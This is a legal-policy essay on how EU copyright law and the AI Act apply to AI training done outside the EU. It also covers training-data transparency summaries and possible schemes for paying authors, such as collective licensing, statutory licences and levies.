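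A company that uses another party's dataset is in the easiest position under territoriality. The research exception lets the maker of a dataset of links to photographs, such as LAION's, copy the pictures despite opt-outs. If an American company then follows the links and stores the pictures in the United States, EU law does not, in Quintais's view, require it to respect the opt-outs either. A photographer could therefore opt out correctly without either organisation having to comply. Requiring companies to respect opt-outs as a condition of entering the EU market would formally close this gap, but a company might still be unable to identify works in a text dataset whose opt-outs were lost before it received them.

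### Can the Act demand more than copyright law does?

Quintais finds it odd to punish a provider for not complying with EU copyright law when it has obeyed every copyright rule that applies to it. This is the least convincing part of his case. Product rules often demand more than the law of the place where the product was made. For example, the EU bans the sale of cosmetics that a company tested on animals to meet EU requirements, even if the country where it tested them allows this. The ban doesn't change that country's law, and the company can still sell there.

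Territoriality limits what an author can sue over, but the EU can still set conditions for products sold on its own market, including conditions on how companies made them. If the legislature had put recital 106 into an article of the Act, Quintais could still have called the rule unwise or badly fitted to copyright, but his case that it had no effect would have been much weaker.

His objection to the market-entry reading therefore depends mostly on the status of recitals and on how much of the rule is in Article 53(1)(c) itself. The provision supports him in part, because it requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a company that copies only in the United States does not breach that law. But it also requires the policy to identify and respect opt-outs, and a crawler in Texas can read and obey an opt-out in a robots.txt file just as one in Berlin can. If the opt-out requirement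 is read as a separate rule of conduct, the recital only explains how far that rule extends, which is a normal use of a recital.

This reading is hard to apply because the Copyright Directive works through 27 national laws, which differ on the form an opt-out must take. Under the territoriality principle, copying inside the EU is subject to the law of the member state where it happens. Copying done entirely in America happens in no member state, so a company could not tell from the Act whether a plain-language notice on a Slovak website counts. A workable market condition would need a common list of accepted opt-outs, which the Commission was still preparing in October 2026.

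Quintais is more convincing about the consequences. He argues that even if the recital became binding, ignoring it would breach only the AI Act, so the illustrator would have no claim for damages in a European court. Only Rosati's theory would give her one, and it has to overcome the territoriality objection directly.

### Where does a foreign crawler make its copy?

In his reply to Peukert, Quintais assumes that scraping European websites takes place in Europe. He doesn't say whether this is still true when the crawler is outside Europe, and the technical process makes the answer uncertain.

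Suppose a crawler in Virginia requests a page from a website's server in Frankfurt. The server reads the page into memory and sends it in packets to the machine in Virginia, which reassembles and stores it. The lasting copy, which the company will use for training, is therefore made in Virginia. The server in Frankfurt makes at most some brief technical copies, and EU law has an exception for certain temporary copies of this kind.

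If only storing the page counts as copying, a crawler in Virginia can scrape all of Europe's newspapers without copying anything in Europe. Peukert's test would then apply EU law to cases that ordinary territoriality excludes, and Quintais would be wrong to call it redundant. If the request to the Frankfurt server counts as part of the copying, the two approaches give largely the same results, and EU law covers much American scraping. The difference matters because a company can run its crawlers outside the EU but has no control over where European publishers host their websites.

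The website's location is also an awkward test. Many publishers use delivery networks that keep copies of their pages in several countries and send each visitor the nearest copy, so a crawler in Virginia may get a German newspaper's article from a server in the same state. A blogger in Berlin may rent space on an American server without knowing it. Whether EU law protected their work would depend on technical arrangements unrelated to where they live or publish.

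Authors may also be able to get round territoriality by relying on copies inside the model itself. The Munich court held in the GEMA case that OpenAI's models contained copies of the song lyrics they had memorised. If that is right, a company that installs such a model on a server in the EU makes a new copy of the lyrics there, wherever the model was trained. Quintais's distinction between training and sale would still hold, but it would not protect the company from a claim about the new copy. This argument helps only authors whose works a model has memorised, not the many others whose works it was trained on but did not retain in recoverable form.

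The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* discusses an Advocate General's opinion, in a dispute about Anne Frank's writings, on when online material is communicated to the public in a particular country. He appeared to ask whether people there could access the material, whereas in recent years the Court of Justice has often asked whether the publisher had targeted them. The post suggests that if the Court followed him, copyright could become easier to enforce, including against AI models trained outside the EU. But this test concerns making material available to the public, so it would help most with what a model delivers to European users. It would not by itself make the earlier copying in Virginia count as copying in Europe.

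### Voluntary extraterritoriality

Quintais's preferred solution is "voluntary extraterritoriality", in which providers would agree to offer a model in the EU only if it complied with EU copyright law throughout its development, wherever that took place. He thinks the law cannot impose this requirement. He found the idea in the second draft of the Code of Practice, published in December 2024, and singled out two of its measures.

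Measure 2.3 would have had providers make reasonable efforts to find out whether third-party datasets complied with copyright, including whether the datasets' makers had respected opt-outs. Quintais notes that this would have extended to datasets compiled outside the EU. It would also have indirectly affected crawlers and dataset makers, since their commercial customers could insist on evidence of compliance.

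Under Measure 2.5, signatories would take reasonable steps to keep their crawlers away from pirate sites, including those on watchlists published by public authorities in the provider's home country. An American company would therefore have had to consult American lists as well as European ones.

The final Code drops Measure 2.3, so it contains no commitment to check the copyright status of third-party datasets. It keeps Measure 2.5 in a narrower form. Signatories must exclude sites that a court or public authority in the EU or the wider European Economic Area has identified as persistent, commercial-scale infringers, so other countries' lists no longer count. Because the commitment concerns web crawling, it does not obviously cover a company that downloads a pirate library's whole archive through a file-sharing network.

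Some of the voluntary approach remains, because the Code's commitment to obey robots.txt has no geographical limit. A signatory that scrapes and trains entirely in the United States has promised to follow it there, so the Code already achieves much of what recital 106 was meant to do for such a company. It does very little when a company trains on somebody else's dataset, which is the case where Quintais most needed it.

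His solution is also in tension with his reading of the law. He relies on "robust policy and market incentives" to make companies sign, and one of the main incentives is that signing makes it easier to show compliance with Article 53. If Article 53 does not require anyone to respect opt-outs in training abroad, a company that trains abroad gains little by promising to do so. The promise is most valuable while companies fear that recital 106 might be enforceable.

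### The question before the Court of Justice

At the March 2026 hearing in Like Company's case against Google, the Court of Justice asked whether Google's training outside Europe escapes copyright rules, according to Preiss (2026) in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*.

In his opinion of 3 November, Szpunar separately discusses whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the Union. This passage is in the hypothetical part of the opinion, which he advises the judges to leave aside. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union does not mention foreign training among his main conclusions. He does want the judges to rule on the chatbot's answers, and he considers that the press publishers' right can apply to them without conflicting with territoriality.

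## Do disclosure and enforcement help authors get paid?

Wherever a company trains its model, an author who wants payment must first find out whether it copied her work, but the company holds the evidence. Kochetkov notes that the training-content summary is rightholders' only routine source of information, so every later step towards payment depends on how detailed the summary is.

### What a summary could prove

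Quintais repeats his 2023 objection that providers cannot list every protected work and its owner. Recital 107 of the AI Act instead describes a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed, names the main datasets, explains other sources in prose and takes account of trade secrets.

A list of sources would be more feasible than a list of works and owners. A company that crawls the web can record the address of every page it saves, and could publish those addresses without knowing who owns what. LAION's dataset already contains addresses for billions of pictures. Such a list would be enormous, however, and companies would say it revealed trade secrets.

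Quintais thinks a summary may help to establish three facts that matter for the TDM exception:

- where the mining took place, and so whether EU copyright law applies
- whether the developer had lawful access to the material
- whether it respected the opt-outs in force at each source when it collected the data.

The points on Quintais's list matter only once the author has shown that the developer copied her work. After that, a court will usually expect the developer to prove that it meets the conditions of any exception it relies on. Authors therefore need the summary most for proving the copying, which Quintais takes for granted in the list.

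The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 with its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), describing it as a "common minimal baseline". The six-page form treats public datasets, private datasets, scraped material, user data and synthetic data separately. According to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), providers must list large public datasets and describe private ones. For scraped material, they must name their crawlers and give the collection period, the type of content and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

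A company that scraped ten million domains would thus name only one million of them, probably leaving out most illustrators' personal websites. The Commission recommends that providers answer rightholders' questions about particular domains, but answering is voluntary.

| What an author needs to prove | Relevant information in the template | How far a complete summary would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copied her work | Large public datasets, top scraped domains | Good evidence for a large site or a searchable dataset, little for a small site |
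| Copying took place in the EU | No specific requirement to give the location | Very little |
| Access was unlawful | Datasets, domains, measures against illegal content | Could reveal a known pirate source, but not how a crawler got past a paywall |
| The developer ignored an opt-out | Crawler names, collection period, measures to respect opt-outs | Useful if the site is listed and the dates are precise |

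The template is most promising for enforcing opt-outs. If a summary lists a newspaper's domain, the newspaper can compare the crawler's name and the collection dates with old versions of its robots.txt file. If the file refused that crawler throughout the period, that would be strong evidence that the content was collected despite the opt-out.

### What providers have published

Few providers had published a summary of their training content by January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five on up to 242 points covering whether the information was complete, clear and usable. Gahntz works for Mozilla and co-wrote the draft template that Quintais called promising.

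The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. It received full marks for disclosing public datasets, so an author can start there to find out whether her pages are in them. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the law on personal information. It had not labelled the document as the required summary, but an author who relied on it could not prove any of Quintais's three facts.

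A high score mainly shows that a provider filled in the form properly. Even Apertus's summary need not show where the copying took place or whether an earlier crawler ignored an opt-out. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) names the public datasets behind the Latvian company Tilde's model and the supercomputer that trained it, LUMI in Finland. That is enough to connect the training with the EU. But Tilde did no crawling of its own, and the paper acknowledges that the company relies on the datasets' makers to have checked for opt-outs.

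The largest providers have since published summaries, but these are not very informative. Two of the researchers who wrote the assessment work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which keeps a public tracker. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version. Common Crawl releases dated collections, so without the version an author cannot look up whether her page was included. Mistral had not named its crawlers, and Anthropic had used phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a certain date.

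By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, as well as 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. Given the gaps found in August, an author would find it very hard to prove any of the three facts from the large commercial providers' summaries alone.

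### From the AI Act to a copyright case

Quintais bases his idea of regulatory spill-over on an overlap between the Act's two duties and the conditions of the TDM exception. The training-content summary is relevant to lawful access, and the copyright policy is relevant to opt-outs. He argues that if a provider fulfils both duties, courts will "probably" presume that it also meets those conditions.

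Breaching the Act does not necessarily mean infringing copyright. A vague summary of training content, for example, is no evidence of unlawful access. Quintais calls the opt-out duty "trickier" but does not elaborate. A company with a badly written policy might still obey every opt-out, but one that systematically ignored opt-outs would probably breach the Act and, where it applies, copyright law.

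On this account, spill-over helps providers more than authors. Spill-over is also open to doubt. Under recital 108, the AI Office is supposed to monitor providers without checking their training data work by work. It could therefore accept a company's copyright policy and training-data summary even if the company's crawler had missed a photographer's opt-out. If a court then presumed that the company had respected her opt-out, it would be relying on a check that nobody had made. Even the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard covers only compliance with the Act itself.

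The AI Office began using its new enforcement powers in August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests covering copyright, but gives the date as 1 September. These requests give authors little to use in court because they are not findings that a company broke the rules.

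If an author does prove infringement, Quintais thinks a court order may threaten a provider more than damages would. In the United States, the greatest risk may be statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim for each work without proving a loss. European damages generally compensate for a loss, such as an unpaid licence fee. But European courts can stop an infringement while a case is pending, prohibit it permanently and order corrective measures. These orders could force a provider to withdraw an AI model from the EU market or even destroy it.

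A court could instead order "model disgorgement", which means removing the improperly used data and reducing its effects on the model. This is much harder than deleting a web page, because training spreads a work's influence across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The provider could retrain the model without the work or try to make the existing model "unlearn" it. A provider could also train parts of a model on separate data so that it can remove one part later. Quintais warns that these methods still need proper development and testing.

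Courts must also consider whether an order is proportionate. A judge is unlikely to order a leading model destroyed over one photograph, so the threat is more credible from a rightholder with a large catalogue.

### Who receives the licensing income?

Large rightholders are also the ones signing licences. By the time Quintais wrote, OpenAI had made deals with Axel Springer, the Financial Times, Le Monde and others, and Microsoft had one with the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. He thinks the AI Act encourages such deals, since they give providers good data and reduce their legal risk. But he found no evidence that the deals had improved individual creators' pay.

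An author can opt out and then sell a licence only if she still owns the relevant rights. If a historian has transferred the copyright in her book to her publisher, the publisher decides whether to opt out, negotiates with the AI company and receives the fee. Her share depends on her contract, which she may have signed long before anyone trained a language model.

Economists and campaigners disagree about whether opt-outs are a good basis for payment. The civil society organisation Communia considers them a fair balance between rightholders and developers. The economist Bertin Martens argues that licensing training data raises costs, limits the supply of data and reduces competition. Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow, writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, fear that dominant media companies will make artists sign away their training rights for little money.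 Quintais thinks some of this criticism is justified. In May 2026 the European Copyright Society likewise warned of a "licensing economy" that leaves creators' consent and the sharing of revenue unresolved.

Articles 18 to 23 of the Copyright Directive give authors and performers some protection in their contracts, including a right to appropriate and proportionate remuneration. Quintais is unsure how well these rules suit AI training. It would be hard, for example, to work out one historian's proportionate share of a fee for a publisher's entire list.

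### Collective licensing and collective bargaining

Authors could license their works together through a collecting society, as songwriters do for radio. Quintais lists five obstacles:

- Most societies can license only uses in their own country, or abroad through agreements with sister societies.
- A society's contracts with its members may not cover training, or the members may already have transferred those rights to publishers or producers.
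- Finding the works, collecting the money and distributing it may cost more than the licence earns.
- Societies usually license their whole repertoire at once, but here they would have to track which works have an opt-out. Developers can use the others for free under the TDM exception.
- EU law does not make collective management compulsory for training rights, so a society can normally license only its own members' works.

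GEMA has shown that a collecting society can change its members' contracts to cover AI, although this does not recover rights that members have already sold. The cost is a harder problem. If a developer paid EUR 10 million for a repertoire of two million texts, each text would earn EUR 5 before the society deducted its expenses. Quintais illustrates the scale of training data with GPT-3, which used about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. TildeOpen, a fairly small model by current standards, used 2 trillion.

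EU law allows licences with extended effect, which could overcome the restriction to members by also covering authors who have not joined the collecting society, unless they opt out. To offer such a licence, a society must represent enough rightholders, and individual licensing must be impractical. Quintais knew of no society in the EU that met the conditions for AI training, although Spain was considering a scheme. He suggests that societies might do better to sell their repertoires as ready-made datasets with good ownership information.

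Quintais considers collective bargaining even more important. A collecting society licenses works to users, whereas a union negotiates the terms on which its members work. A union could therefore demand that publishers share their AI income, or negotiate limits on studios' use of AI in place of performers. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA obtained safeguards on the use of AI, and its video game performers went on strike over the issue in 2024.

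Collective bargaining is one way to secure proportionate pay, according to the Copyright Directive's preamble. Competition law can be an obstacle because many authors are self-employed, and independent businesses normally may not fix prices together. Quintais points to 2022 Commission guidelines that recognise the right of some self-employed authors to make collective agreements.

Collective bargaining directly addresses the risk that publishers will keep licensing income instead of passing it on to authors. But Quintais admits that it needs more research, and the American examples come from industries with strong unions and identifiable employers. An illustrator who posts her work online may have nobody to bargain with except the AI company, which can copy her pictures without hiring her.

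### A statutory licence or a levy

Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia propose replacing the opt-out with a statutory licence. Commercial developers could mine protected works without asking permission but would have to pay. Collecting societies would manage the money under public supervision, and legislators or an appointed authority would set criteria for fair payment.

Quintais doubts that the EU would repeal its recent opt-out rule and create a new supervisory body. He also asks who would pay authors, since dataset makers, model providers and system providers may all be involved, and how each country would calculate and distribute its share. The most serious difficulty is territorial, because if the duty to pay depends on copying in the EU, a company could avoid it by training elsewhere. Authors would also lose their right to refuse the use of their work for training.

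Martin Senftleben's proposal avoids many of these problems because it concerns outputs. Providers of AI systems that can replace human writing, art or music would pay a percentage of their revenue, wherever they trained the model. Collecting societies would use the money for financial support, training and new opportunities for authors. Nobody would need to identify the works behind a particular output.

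Quintais objects that many outputs do not copy anyone's work, so the levy would amount to a tax. In cases on levies for private copying, the Court of Justice has required a link between the levy and the use of protected works. Senftleben finds that link in training, since the systems learned from protected works. Quintais replies that training and outputs fall under different rules, so the use of works in training cannot justify a levy on outputs. He adds that the levy would in effect charge for ideas and styles, which copyright does not protect, and that nobody can calculate fair compensation for an unidentified harm.

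These are strong objections to calling the levy copyright, but weaker objections to the levy itself, because governments can tax an industry to support people whose work it displaces. For an individual author, the greater drawback is that the money would support authors in general and might never reach those whose works the company used.

### What lawmakers have taken up

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution does not change the law, and the Commission has since replied to it. The table compares the reply with the full text of the resolution.

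| Idea | Parliament | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Work-by-work list of training content | Supports it in the preamble | Keeps the template, but will review it if necessary |
| Opt-out registry | Wants the Commission to assess one run by the EU's intellectual property office | Finalising a study on a registry that recognises works by digital fingerprints |
| Voluntary collective licensing | Supports it, sector by sector | Will explore measures to make licensing easier |
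| Statutory licence | Opposes a global flat-rate licence and insists on the right to refuse | Makes no such proposal |
| Output levy | No general levy, but wants compensation for news outlets that lose traffic and revenue to AI | Will assess whether current law limits such losses |
| Collective bargaining | Does not mention it | Does not mention it |

Parliament also wants courts to presume that a developer used a protected work if it has not met the resolution's transparency requirements. The developer could rebut the presumption, but would pay the author's reasonable legal costs if she won. This would help authors with the difficult first step of proving use, and breaches of transparency rules would have an effect in court, which Quintais says they often lack today. But the requirements include the itemised list. If Quintais is right that nobody can produce one, almost every developer would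 face the presumption, even with an honest summary. The Commission has promised only to investigate ways to strengthen rightholders' position in enforcement.

To get authors paid, Parliament has chosen voluntary licensing, which is close to the approach whose obstacles Quintais describes. It also asks the Commission to examine immediate payment for past uses. GESAC, which represents the European authors' societies that would administer many of the licences, welcomed the vote in *Plenary vote* (2026).

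The Commission replied that it was still preparing the review of the Copyright Directive. The review will examine the TDM exceptions and whether creators need further measures because of AI, but the Commission did not commit to any particular change in the law.
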